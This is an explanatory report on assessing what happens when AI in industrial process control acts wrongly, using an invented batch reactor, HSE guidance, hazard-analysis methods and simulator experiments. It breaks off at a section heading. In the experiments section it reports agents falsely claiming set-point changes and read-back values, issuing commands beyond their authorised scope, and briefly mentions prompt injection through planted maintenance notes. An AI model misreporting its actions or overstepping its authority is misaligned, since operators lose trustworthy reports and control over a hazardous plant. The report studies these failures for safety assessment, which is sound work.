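# Assessing what happens when an AI in industrial control goes wrong, before giving it authority over safety

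## How plants are controlled and protected, and what authority an AI can hold

Chemical works, power stations and many factories run under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures and flows, computers compare the measurements with the values the staff want, and valves and motors correct the difference. Companies have begun to add artificial intelligence to these systems, much of it trained on plant data. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 uses from 14 sectors for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. Some systems draft safety documents or check camera images for missing protective gear, and others help control equipment. Many of the entries came from an anonymous survey, run mostly through LinkedIn, so the collection shows the variety of uses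 better than it shows how common each one is.

Before a company lets an AI control anything that matters to safety, someone has to work out what the plant would do if the AI acted wrongly, and what would stop the harm. Most of the concepts needed for this are older than AI.

### The control loop

Automatic control rests on a loop with three parts. A sensor measures something, say the temperature in a vessel. A controller compares the measurement with the set point, which is the target value it tries to hold. If the vessel is too warm, the controller sends a signal to a valve, the valve lets more cooling water through, the temperature falls, and the sensor picks up the fall. Then the cycle repeats. A large plant has a great many such loops, and together they make up the basic control system, the ordinary automation that keeps the process running. (Standards call it the basic process control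 system.)

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) further divides the controller into a rule for choosing actions and a model of the process, which is the controller's current estimate of the plant's state. This model amounts to one number in a thermostat, but it can be large and hard to inspect in a learned system. In both cases, the controller acts on its model, which may not match the plant.

An AI can supply the loop with an estimate in place of a measurement, replace the controller, or choose the set point and leave an ordinary controller to maintain it.

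### Alarms, trips and relief valves

HSE's *Control systems* points out that companies install basic control systems mainly for economic reasons. Safety depends on further safeguards, meaning anything that prevents an accident or reduces its harm, including equipment, software and people. Several safeguards act in order as a situation gets worse.

The first safeguard is an alarm, which sounds when a measurement leaves its normal range. The operator (here always the person in the control room) then has to understand the problem and act in time. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system the operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. It accepts a claim as low as one in a hundred, but no lower, if the training, instructions and alarm design have been prepared with exceptional care. Engineers call this fraction the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance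 that a safeguard does not work when the plant needs it.

Part of the problem is the number of alarms. In *Safe cyber*, Jasi reports an explanation from Sarabjit Purewal, a specialist inspector at HSE. Designers included only essential alarms on the old hard-wired panels because each one cost money. When computer screens made extra alarms free, plants added hundreds. During an incident they all went off together, and the operator had no time to make sense of them.

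If the operator does not fix the problem, the safety instrumented system takes over. It has separate sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed, for example by cutting off the feed. HSE distinguishes between trips and interlocks. A trip reacts to the state of the plant and normally stays in force until someone resets it. An interlock blocks an action beforehand for as long as a stated condition holds. For example, it can block the feed while the stirrer is off. According to HSE, the actuators (the valves and switchgear that carry out the command) are often the least reliable part of a trip.

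ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a supplier's guide, places the relief valve and the rupture disk after the automatic shutdown in the sequence of protections. Both open under excess pressure and let the contents out before the vessel bursts. Purely mechanical versions need no signal or software, so nothing on the plant's network can switch them off. Dikes and emergency services come next and can only limit the damage.

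The basic control system corrects many disturbances before anyone notices, but HSE's instruction for evaluating risk is to treat its failure as part of what starts an accident, rather than to count the system as the first line of defence. A company also may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, which is about once in eleven years of continuous running (own arithmetic). The failure or error that starts an accident sequence is called the initiating event. An AI working through the basic control system should be counted as a possible source of such events, so the company can't also count that control system as protection against the AI.

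A safeguard counts as a protection layer only if it can stop a given accident by itself, independently of the accident's cause and of the other layers. This independence is harder to maintain in a plant than to show on a diagram. HSE asks companies to look for shared components, power supplies, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff, because any of these can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

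The shared cause can also be a habit. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) describes an accident that did tens of millions of dollars of damage at a plant with several layers of protection. Staff had put the pressure control in manual so that they could push a slurry through the pipes before it solidified. They had also bypassed the high-pressure interlock and disabled the relief valves, because the valves had leaked after earlier openings. The plant still had all its layers on paper, but the site was used to switching safeguards off to keep production going.

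### Maloperation

In that case people had defeated the equipment. Accidents also happen when every part of a plant is working, so the assessment needs a broader concept than "failure". Here, "maloperation" means any action that a control system or a person wrongly takes or omits, whatever the cause.

An old safety newsletter from the chemical company ICI, in the archive of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), describes a computer-controlled batch reactor programmed to respond to any fault in the plant by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls as they were. One day a signal reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor. This was a particularly dangerous time to freeze the controls, because the cooling has to be adjusted to match the heat of the reaction. The newsletter concludes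 that the most serious hazards probably come from faults of analysis, in which people treat the computer as a black box that will do what they want.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, has the same structure. According to *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through very sensitive sensors in the legs. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which engineers expected but nobody had included in the software requirements. No part had broken, but the software registered the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

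Withholding a needed action can cause an accident too. Leveson and Thomas also describe an airliner whose software stopped the pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, which was a sensible interlock. On a very wet runway, the wheels skidded over the water, the software's conditions for being on the ground were not met, and the interlock blocked the braking that the pilots needed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

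Leaving the cause out of the definition lets an analyst start from the action and follow its physical effects without first settling why an AI might take it. A reactor that loses its cooling heats up in the same way whether a bug, a bad measurement, an intruder or a tired operator closed the valve. The cause matters later because it affects how often the action will happen, and because some causes also disable the safeguards. If a false temperature reading leads the AI to act wrongly, any alarm that uses the same sensor will receive the same false reading.

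### Five kinds of authority

How much harm a maloperation can do depends on the AI's authority, which is what it is technically able and permitted to change in the plant. There are five kinds of authority.

At the lowest level of authority, the AI only advises. It recommends a lower temperature or an earlier repair, and a person decides. Nine security agencies from seven countries recommend passing such advice through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in 2025 by CISA, the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, also warns that staff come to rely on the AI, miss what it misses, and lose the skill of running the plant by hand. Advice is therefore a form of authority, because a wrong recommendation has the same effect as a wrong command if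 the operator follows it. Whether the operator catches the error depends on their attention and knowledge at the time.

An AI with the second kind of authority writes set points within fixed ranges, while the ordinary control loop still makes the moment-to-moment adjustments. The ranges limit each value, but by themselves they don't limit how quickly the values change or how two of them combine. For example, a low temperature and a fast feed may each be harmless alone but dangerous together.

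An AI can also operate equipment directly, opening valves and starting pumps with no ordinary controller in between. CISA and its partners urge caution here because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. They also note that AI systems may respond too slowly for the strict timing that some control tasks need. In guidance on control systems written well before the present generation of AI, HSE calls the use of any learning system for direct process control "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. Autonomous control is now one of the standard categories in Chambers and colleagues' scheme for classifying industrial AI.

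The fourth kind is authority to change alarms or interlocks. Its danger is easy to miss because production carries on as before when the AI raises an alarm limit, silences a nuisance alarm or bypasses an interlock during a start-up. The damage shows only when another fault occurs and the safeguard is missing. There is good reason to want an AI for this work, since the alarm floods that Purewal described are a real problem and thinning them out is tedious. But whenever an AI suppresses an alarm, it decides that the operator will not see that warning. HSE wants a named procedure for any override of a protective system, with authorisation, recording and review.

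Last, the AI can itself be the safeguard that recognises danger and shuts the plant down. The maloperation to fear is then mostly a failure to act. In Jasi's report, Purewal objects that engineers can validate conventional software against its specification before use, whereas the performance of an AI is "normally assured in operation". That kind of assurance suits a safeguard poorly. Systems in HSE's low-demand category have to act no more than once a year, so they gather hardly any operating experience in the situations that matter. CISA and its partners say that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

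These five are not strictly ordered by danger. Direct control of a warehouse fan may matter less than advice on how to restart a reactor. The assessment is meant to identify safety-relevant authority, which is authority whose wrong use could cause an accident or weaken a safeguard. Whether authority over a particular set point is safety-relevant depends on the plant and can't be determined from the AI's job description.

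### What the AI is meant to change, and what it can reach

An AI's nominal authority is what the design documents grant it, and its reachable authority is what its accounts, software and network connections would let it do. The two often differ, and reachable authority sets the upper limit on the harm the AI could cause.

Remote diagnostic tools, which let an outside specialist connect to a plant's control system, raise the same problem. HSE guidance sorts them into passive tools that only monitor, active tools that can operate controls, and interactive tools that can change software. HSE also asks companies to consider whether a tool could operate outside its restricted mode under fault conditions. A tool labelled "monitoring only" may still be able to send commands if its connection can carry them.

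HSE's guidance on cyber security lists what a plant's industrial network typically includes: control systems, safety instrumented systems, data servers, programming interfaces, programmable drives and sensors, and links to the corporate network outside. Layers that look separate on a diagram may therefore share a network connection. The guidance counts accidental actions among the threats, alongside deliberate attack. Butcher (2019), in slides for HSE, notes that a threat arriving over the network can act directly on both the control systems and the safety systems.

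Suppose an AI is permitted to write two set points, but the installer gave it an account with engineering rights because that was the quickest way to get it running. Its nominal authority is the two set points, but its reachable authority includes the alarm limits. The same distinction applies when the AI is restricted to a range of values. If only the AI's own code enforces the range, one fault in that code can remove the restriction. If the controller rejects values outside the range, the AI would first have to change the controller's configuration, and the analyst has to find out whether it can.

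CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the plant's network to the AI, so that the AI never has standing access to the network. This works well for an AI that only advises. An AI that writes set points needs some access, and the safety question is then how narrow that access is. If the company has kept it narrow enough that the AI can reach only what it is meant to control, assessing the AI's reachable authority instead of its nominal authority takes little extra work.

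### The example reactor

In a hypothetical reactor, a pump slowly feeds one reactant into a vessel that already holds the rest of the mixture. The reaction gives off heat, which cooling removes, and the control system normally keeps the mixture at 80 °C. An AI writes the feed rate and the temperature set point, so it has authority of the second kind.

The slow feed is a safety measure. Chemical Processing's *Keep cool when designing batch reactors* recommends adding a reactant continuously at a controlled rate, rather than all at the start, to limit the reaction rate. If each portion reacts soon after it arrives, it releases heat in small amounts that the cooling can handle, and stopping the feed soon stops the heat release.

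Whether that condition holds depends on temperature. In a colder vessel, the reaction slows while the feed continues, so unreacted material accumulates without obvious signs of danger. When the contents warm up again, this material starts to react and gives off heat, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains that this can become uncontrollable because, as the temperature rises, the rate of cooling increases linearly while the rate of heat production increases exponentially. Past a certain point, the cooling cannot keep up, and the result is what engineers call a thermal runaway.

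The figures below are all invented, and they stay fixed throughout.

| Property of the invented reactor | Value |
|---|---|
| Normal temperature | 80 °C |
| Range within which the AI may set the temperature | 60 to 90 °C |
| Warming if the whole charge reacted without cooling | 150 °C |
| Temperature above which the contents decompose violently | 170 °C |
| Unreacted share at 80 °C | 25% |
| Unreacted share at 75 °C | 40% |
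| Unreacted share at 65 °C with fast feed | 75% |
| Time for a dangerous amount to build up in a cold vessel | 40 minutes |
| Time to reach 170 °C once the reaction takes off | 6 minutes |

The unreacted share determines how much of the 150 °C of warming is still to come. 65 °C is well within the permitted range. A range designed to prevent overheating would have stopped the AI from requesting 120 °C but still let it cool the vessel and speed up the feed.

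The process safety time is the time between the initiating event and the accident if nothing intervenes. In this reactor, most of it passes during the quiet build-up, so only minutes are left by the time the thermometer shows an alarming temperature.

Overcooling a reactor can lead to an explosion, as it did at a British dye factory on 9 June 1996. The factory had carried out the process many hundreds of times before (Partington and Waldram, 2001, *Runaway Reaction During Production of an Azo Dye Intermediate*). *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (AIChE, 2018) describes the sequence of events. Operators controlled the feed by hand over about five hours, during which the batch should have stayed between 30 and 40 °C. Early on it overheated to almost 50 °C, and they stopped the feed. They then cooled the batch to 25 °C, which was too cold, and restarted the feed. When the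 feed was complete, the available cooling could no longer hold the temperature, and the 2.3 cubic metre vessel exploded. Its top landed about 150 metres away, but nobody was hurt.

The precedent is imperfect because laboratory studies and simulations left it in doubt whether the accumulated material, roughly 30% of the feed, was enough to cause the runaway (AIChE, 2018). Another source of heat, such as steam leaking into the vessel's jacket, may also have been needed. Still, the accumulated material made the reactor more vulnerable to any such source, and it built up because of an ordinary action, cooling a batch that had been too hot. An AI with write access to a temperature set point and a feed rate could do the same.

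Industry already has methods for studying such accidents. In slides that HSE marks as not necessarily its policy, Chambers (2025) proposes adapting four of them to AI: HAZOP, in which a team works through possible deviations from normal operation; FMECA, which lists how each part can fail and how serious each failure would be; fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of causes; and layer of protection analysis, which examines the independent safeguards against a given accident. He presents the combination as a possible first step towards a practical framework. Whichever methods a company picks, it has to establish what would happen if the AI on this reactor did the worst its access allows, and what would stop it.

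## How an AI in a control system can go wrong

An AI affects a plant by sending commands to controllers and equipment, advising people, and changing alarms. Sometimes it causes harm by sending nothing. An analyst can therefore sort its errors by what reaches the plant.

### What reaches the plant

The table divides wrong outputs into nine forms, with examples from the invented reactor. The last three examples assume an AI with authority or access beyond the two set points it is supposed to write.

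| Wrong output | Example on the invented reactor |
|---|---|
| Wrong value | A set point of 75 °C instead of 80 °C, which raises the unreacted share from 25% to 40% |
| Right value too early, too late or for too long | The AI slows the feed, but only after the vessel has been cold for 40 minutes |
| No output, or a frozen one | The feed rate stays at its last value while the vessel cools |
| Oscillation | The set point swings between 65 and 90 °C, so material accumulates in the cold phases and reacts in the warm ones |
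| Steps in the wrong order | The AI speeds up the feed first and warms the vessel afterwards |
| Values within range but dangerous together | 65 °C and a fast feed, which leave 75% unreacted |
| Wrong advice | The AI recommends quick reheating of a cold vessel full of unreacted material |
| Hidden or misranked alarm | The low-temperature warning sits at the bottom of a long list |
| Command through a path nobody meant to grant | The AI raises an alarm limit through an account with engineering rights |

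A wrong value may be a reasonable response to some other situation. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) put agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by itself) in charge of a simulated plant that makes acetone. In one run a drum was leaking, and the agent lowered the drum's level set point. The controller then drew off more liquid to reach the lower level, and the plant tripped after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 without the agent.

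Timing matters more for language models than for ordinary controllers because language models can take minutes to decide. In the same experiments, the slowest combination of model and checking method took an average of 405 seconds per decision. The invented reactor takes 360 seconds to reach 170 °C from the start of the runaway, so a correct command from that system would come too late (own arithmetic). The simulator's clock was paused while the agents decided, so delays did not affect their results. Designers can plan for slow decisions. For example, *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system that hands control to the safety system if it finds no safe plan within a time limit.

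Inaction caused harm at the ICI reactor, where the control system froze the controls just after the catalyst was added. A language model can also fail to act. For example, the smallest model that Vyas and Mercangöz used did nothing in four scenarios where a pump had failed and a standby pump was available, unless they added a layer of structured checks.

An AI can make a slow process oscillate by correcting it again before earlier corrections have taken effect. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents change set points on a real test plant that dries air for industrial use. Its test chamber takes hours to respond fully to a new temperature setting, and the agents received a prompt to continue every ten minutes. An AI that made a correction at every prompt would keep adding changes before it saw the effects of earlier ones, and would later have to reverse them. The plant's software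 enforces a waiting time between automated changes.

The order of steps matters even when every value stays within its range. If the invented reactor's AI warms a cold vessel before speeding up the feed, the material reacts soon after it arrives. If it speeds up the feed first, unreacted material accumulates until the vessel warms.

Wrong advice is the easiest of these errors to measure. Joo and Kim tested four language models on nine situations from their plant's records, each with a tempting misreading built in. In one, a drying rotor stopped twice, which looked like a fault, but the unit's own automatic control had stopped it. When the models had only the names and units of the measurements, they avoided the main misreading in about 60% of trials. Giving them a long text about the plant raised that to 80%. In the remaining trials, an operator who trusted the advice could have searched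 for a fault that did not exist.

An AI can also raise false alarms. CISA and its partners warn that these may shut a plant down unnecessarily, and that they distract operators, who then make further mistakes.

An AI may also try to act through paths that nobody meant to grant it. Joo and Kim recorded that AI agents on a real plant issued commands outside their authorised scope in 2026. A separate software layer refused the commands. Nobody had told the agents their limits, so the result is poor evidence that they would disregard a known limit, but it does show that an agent's goal alone will not keep it within its authority.

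### Where wrong outputs come from

Some situations are missing from an AI's training data. A plant that has run well for years has very little data on the start of an accident, when a wrong command does the most harm. A related cause of errors is drift, in which the plant changes but the model doesn't. CISA and its partners note that changes to a production process can reduce a model's accuracy. In the invented reactor, this could happen if a new supplier's raw material reacted more slowly.

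If a system keeps learning in operation to address this, its behaviour changes after the safety assessment. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, states that the operator would have to show that every possible change is safe, and that this is infeasible in most cases. Retraining under supervision is a separate matter and belongs with the staged extension of authority.

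Faulty sensors mislead both learned and ordinary controllers. In a test by Vyas and Mercangöz, a pressure sensor on the reactor began reading too low. Monitoring software detected within a minute that the readings had become inconsistent. The ordinary controller kept acting on the false pressure, and the larger disturbance to the plant appeared about half an hour after the fault. In a longer run without any agent, the plant eventually tripped on a high level in a different vessel, so the cause would have been hard to guess from that vessel alone.

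The objective can be wrong even when every reading is correct. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a score. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), the standard algorithms do not guarantee that the controller respects safety limits, either during learning or afterwards. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) warns that a better score does not make a controller safe or robust. Suppose the score on the invented reactor rewards output and penalises overheating. A colder vessel can take a faster feed before it overheats, so the AI could learn to run at 65 °C with the pump at full speed. Its score would improve while the unreacted share rose to 75%, because the score does not account for unreacted material.

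Leaving something out of the input can have a similar effect. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), a language model received a summary of a simulated plant that listed target and measured values side by side but not the difference between them. In one scenario the product missed its target composition by 13.6 percentage points, and the model did nothing about it in all three runs. When the summary included the difference, the model corrected the composition every time.

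Unlike ordinary controllers, language models can also go wrong by inventing facts. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs on the real plant, the agents reported set-point changes that had never happened. In one of these runs, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back from the plant. Twice it read that the set point had not moved and attributed this to the plant. The share of factual claims in a run that lacked support in what the agent had just read was 24% to 68% with one model and 4% to 19% with another, which consulted the plant at every turn. These percentages are approximate because two language models did the scoring, and one of them was the model with the lower share.

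Finally, somebody may tamper with the AI or its inputs. CISA and its partners list manipulated data, models and software among the risks, along with prompt injection, in which the AI follows text planted in its input as an instruction. This means that more kinds of input can affect how a plant is controlled. An ordinary controller never reads maintenance notes, for example, but an AI agent may read one and act on it.

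### Why the assessment can start from the outputs

A single cause can produce several of the nine forms. Suppose the thermometer in the invented reactor reads 5 °C too high. The ordinary controller then holds the vessel at 75 °C while the screen shows 80 °C, and the unreacted share rises to 40% before the AI does anything. The AI may then lower the set point because the vessel seems warm, or postpone a correction that is already due. If it also advises the operator, it may recommend more cooling. If it ranks alarms, it may treat a genuine warning from another instrument as an outlier.

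Different causes can also lead to the same action. A badly chosen score, a false reading, an invented fact or a planted instruction could each lead the AI to combine 65 °C with a fast feed.

An analysis that starts from causes can't be completed, because nobody can list everything that might mislead a learned system. According to Adelard's report, hazard analysis is very hard for AI applications because they generally lack a specification of what they should do and the way they reach decisions is opaque. The report recommends considering the whole system around the AI before the AI component. The outputs are far fewer than the possible causes. The invented reactor's AI writes two set points, and a team can take each through the nine forms in an afternoon or two, much as hazard studies already do with guide words.

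Such a list encourages people to examine one command at a time, but a long series of small changes can put a plant in a state that no single change would. The team therefore has to consider sequences as well, and there are many more sequences than single commands. The list also doesn't show how often each item occurs. The best evidence on that so far comes from simulators.

### Experiments with AI in charge

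Most of the failures in these experiments are trips, meaning that a simulated safeguard worked as intended. The results therefore show how often the AI left a problem for the safety system to handle, not how often a real plant would have had an accident.

Alhazmi used the Tennessee Eastman process, a common simulation based on an industrial chemical plant that cannot run steadily without control. The language model supervised the ordinary controllers. It could change set points within limits, switch on ready-made protective functions or order a shutdown, but it could not move valves directly. Alhazmi ran each set-up through 13 situations three times, with different measurement noise each time, for 39 runs per set-up of 48 simulated hours each.

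Basic control alone tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. A more elaborate conventional controller, engineered for this plant, never tripped. Four set-ups using three different language models tripped 3 times in 156 runs. Two of them never tripped, one tripped once and one tripped twice.

The comparison with basic control overstates the AI's benefit, because Alhazmi's basic version had two protective functions switched off and the AI could switch them on. A simple table of fixed rules with the same information and options kept the plant within its limits just as well as the AI did. The rules were much worse at diagnosis, identifying the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous runs, whereas the main language model did so at some point in all 15. A correct diagnosis is useful to whoever has to repair the plant, but it did not make the model any better than the rules at preventing trips.

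In one of the three failures, a model mistook a harmless disturbance for several faults at once. Basic control would have handled it, but the model's corrections drained a vessel until an interlock stopped the plant after 16.5 hours. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action, and 41 of those 42 runs came to no harm. Two of the three failures developed through a series of actions that each passed the automatic check. Alhazmi works for SABIC, a chemical company. The tests included no faulty sensors, which are one of the main causes of wrong outputs.

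Vyas and Mercangöz made their simulated plant break down more often. Pumps failed, cooling weakened, a drum leaked or a sensor read low, sometimes with three faults at once. In 18 of the 20 scenarios, the plant stopped when only the ordinary controls and safety functions responded. They then ran the simulation 500 times with four small language models and five ways of checking the models' commands. With the three more capable models, the plant stopped in 5 to 11 scenarios, depending on the set-up, and with the smallest, in 7 to 15.

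Part of that remainder is not the AI's fault. In four scenarios with lost cooling, no single action open to the agents would have kept the plant within its limits, so an orderly shutdown would have been a good result. In other scenarios, the agent caused new problems. When one fault reduced the plant's ability to vent hydrogen, two agents responded by repeatedly cutting throughput and changing pressure. The plant tripped on a low level elsewhere, after the original fault had ended. Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops between set-ups means little.

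The third experiment, in Rosenthal's *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), compared a language model with a stronger alternative, model predictive control, an established method that calculates its next moves from a mathematical model of the plant. The language model set new targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, with ten runs for each test condition. When the task was to bring the column to its required product quality from an unusual starting point, the language model's accumulated error was about a third as large as model predictive control's. When a disturbance hit a column already on target, the language model's error was about ten times as large. A second language model did less badly against disturbances, with roughly double the error of model predictive control in the runs that finished. On that evidence, a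 language model should not be used to hold a plant steady, which is what most control consists of.

Rosenthal also found a failure that is hard to notice as it develops. At one operating point, after the feed increased, the agent abandoned the product specification in 6 of 10 runs. As the column drifted, the agent adopted the drifted state as its new target, and the column then followed that target. A safety check simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead against nine limits, and the early proposals passed all nine. By the time the check blocked a proposal, its safe substitute, the last approved target, had drifted too. With one extra line in its instructions, the agent did not repeat the behaviour in ten further runs. This is encouraging, but somebody had to see the failure to know which line to add. The study has a single author and a single simulated column, so the exact ratios are less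 reliable than the pattern.

Two smaller results also show no clear advantage for language models in routine control. On a simulated stirred-tank reactor, *Numbers Beat Words* (2026) found that a classical method of tuning the controller left an error of 0.106, close to the optimum of 0.102, while a language model left an error of 0.162. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a language-model controller performed about as well as a conventional one, but it occasionally failed to follow instructions and only roughly approximated the process equations.

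*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) studied how to decide whether a controller trained by reinforcement learning is fit for use. It tested controllers for Tennessee Eastman and for a simulated paper machine under noisy sensors, delays, drift and sticking valves, and classed a controller as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of conditions. Of the controllers its method approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The method's guarantee covers only the mix of conditions in the test, 70% of which was normal operation, so a situation missing from both the training and the test would go unnoticed.

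All of this happened in software. On Joo and Kim's real plant, the agents brought the temperature or humidity into the target range in 12 of 14 runs, and the safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Drying air tolerates more error than running a reactor does.

### Do AI errors differ in kind?

One argument for treating AI errors as a separate category is that they look plausible, whereas a broken valve is obviously broken. On this view, an AI that is wrong still produces a sensible-looking number and a fluent reason for it. Rosenthal's drifting column fits this description well, since every early target seemed fine.

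But conventional control makes plausible errors too. In Rosenthal's own tests, the version of model predictive control that performed best under normal conditions did badly under abnormal ones, because it kept calculating the best moves from a simplified model that no longer matched the column. People also make plausible errors, such as cooling an overheated batch at the British dye factory.

Accident records suggest that people have long misjudged ordinary automation. In *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan (2025) compared American investigation reports on 30 accidents in process plants and 30 involving automated vehicles. Only the vehicles used AI, which they relied on to perceive the road. Even so, 23 of the plant accidents, compared with 29 of the vehicle accidents, fell under human error, over-reliance on automation, passive monitoring or confusion about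 which mode the automation was in. Mode confusion was about equally common in both groups, with four plant accidents and three vehicle accidents (own arithmetic from the published percentages).

Human intervention failed in 25 of the plant accidents and 20 of the vehicle accidents. These counts don't show how often operators fail, because they exclude cases where an operator prevented an accident. The categories are also rough, since a language model helped extract the data and one author did most of the coding. Still, investigators found these failures in plants without any AI, which is enough for the present question.

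So plausibility alone does not distinguish AI errors from others. The invented reports on Joo and Kim's plant come closer to a real difference. A conventional optimiser with a bad model sends a wrong number, but its log still correctly records what it sent. Joo and Kim's agent gave a false account of its own actions, including the confirmation a supervisor would have asked for. People also sometimes sign for checks they never made, but engineers don't expect this from a controller.

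In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's set-ups, a second call to the same language model approved or rejected each proposed command. With the smallest model, stops rose from 13 to 15. With a better model, they rose from 9 to 11 in one series and fell from 7 to 6 in another. A reviewer that sees only a description of the plant can find a wrong action as convincing as the AI that proposed it did. When fixed rules instead checked the evidence, authority and procedure behind each command, the smallest model's stops fell from 13 to 7. The rules also forced the model to fill in a structured record, which may account for part of the improvement.

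## Finding the AI actions that could cause an accident

Fixed rules can only stop dangers that somebody has already identified. In process plants, engineers identify them through hazard analysis. Four hazard analysis methods also work for an AI, although they were designed for other systems. HAZOP starts from the process, FMECA from the components, STPA from the commands, and consequence-driven engineering from the accident. In the invented reactor example, the starting point largely determines whether a team notices that a cold vessel and a running feed are dangerous together.

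### Deviations from the intended process

The chemical industry developed HAZOP (hazard and operability study) for its own plants in the early 1960s, according to Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*. A trained facilitator leads a team of specialists, who work from accurate and complete drawings of the plant. They divide the plant into parts and state what each part should do. Then they combine each process quantity, such as temperature or flow, with guide words such as "more", "less", "none", "reverse", "early" and "late". For every resulting deviation that makes sense, they record possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and further measures.

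*Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reactor. The deviation is a temperature above the design limit, the cause is a blocked cooling line, and the consequence is a runaway reaction. The safeguard is an automatic shutdown, and the recommendation is better monitoring of the cooling. An AI is easy to add to this analysis by listing "the AI closes the cooling valve" as another cause beside "blocked cooling line". The other entries stay the same.

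A worksheet for the invented reactor might begin like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence a team might record |
|---|---|---|
| More temperature | AI writes too high a set point | Faster reaction, possible decomposition above 170 °C |
| Less temperature | AI writes too low a set point | Slower reaction, longer batch |
| More feed | AI writes too high a feed rate | More heat, so the cooling has to work harder |
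| No feed | Pump stops | Batch stops |

A team that knew about the 1996 explosion at the British dye factory would add that unreacted material accumulates in a cold vessel. But the worksheet doesn't require anyone to consider this, and "longer batch" looks like a complete answer. The entry for more feed is similarly weak because it rests on the unstated assumption that the vessel is at 80 °C, where the material reacts soon after it arrives. Wright and colleagues describe HAZOP as focused on separate, independent failures, but the danger here comes from two deviations at once.

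Teams don't examine every pair of deviations because there are too many. Ten process quantities and seven guide words give 70 single deviations, which already take several days to discuss. Pairing deviations of different quantities gives 2,205 combinations (own arithmetic).

Analysts may also dismiss a pair of errors that they do identify. According to Wright and colleagues, they often discard scenarios that need several independent events, because the combined probability is very low. In an example invented for this report, a team estimates that the temperature set point will be wrongly low in one batch in 100, and that the feed will be wrongly fast in one batch in 100. If the two errors were independent, they would coincide in one batch in 10,000. But one AI writes both values, and one badly chosen score could produce both errors, so the real figure might be close to one in 100.

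Wright and colleagues suggest extending HAZOP to information. The team states what data should arrive at each point and asks how it could be wrong. On the invented reactor, "temperature reading higher than the true temperature" becomes a deviation in its own right, and it means the vessel is colder than the screen shows. An established variant, CHAZOP (control hazard and operability study), covers failures of the control system itself, including its software, its power supply and the people who use it. Teams typically carry it out after the ordinary HAZOP. For a plant that already has a HAZOP on file, a CHAZOP is probably the easiest way to start examining an AI.

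### Extra guide words for AI

In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) tried new guide words on a small self-driving vehicle in a factory. The vehicle carries raw materials to machines and takes finished parts to the next station. It has no guide wires or tracks. An AI decides all steering and speed from cameras and laser distance measurements, and must avoid people, pallets and other vehicles.

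The main additions are "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Under misinterpretation, the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space and hits a person or a fixed structure. Under overconfidence, it misjudges its clearance from an obstacle and attempts a risky manoeuvre. Under drift, its performance worsens as the surroundings change or the equipment ages, and its movements become erratic. The worksheet also includes "bias amplification", where the vehicle is worse at detecting certain types of object, such as dark ones, and "generalisation failure", where it meets an arrangement of obstacles unlike anything in its training.

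The worksheets are conceptual illustrations of an adapted analysis, and the slides state that they neither change existing guidance nor necessarily reflect HSE policy. Chambers considers the case study practical evidence for the adapted method, which seems too strong because no second team analysed the same vehicle with the ordinary guide words. Nobody knows whether the new guide words found anything that "more speed" or "late stop" would have missed. Heikkilä and colleagues were free to add guide words for autonomy when they ran a HAZOP on self-driving container carriers, but did not find any they needed.

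The new words, such as "overconfidence", also describe something inside the AI, whereas old ones such as "more" and "late" describe what happens in the plant. Using the new words alone would bring back the difficulty of listing everything that could mislead a learned system. They work better as prompts for the column of causes, where they give the process engineers specific questions to ask the AI specialists.

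"Misinterpretation" is a useful prompt for the invented reactor. A vessel that gives off little heat may have finished reacting, or it may be so cold that the reaction has hardly begun. An AI that judges progress by heat alone could mistake a cold vessel for one that has finished reacting, and speed up the feed when doing so is most dangerous. "Drift" would lead the team to ask about changes in the raw material.

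### Failures of components and their priority numbers

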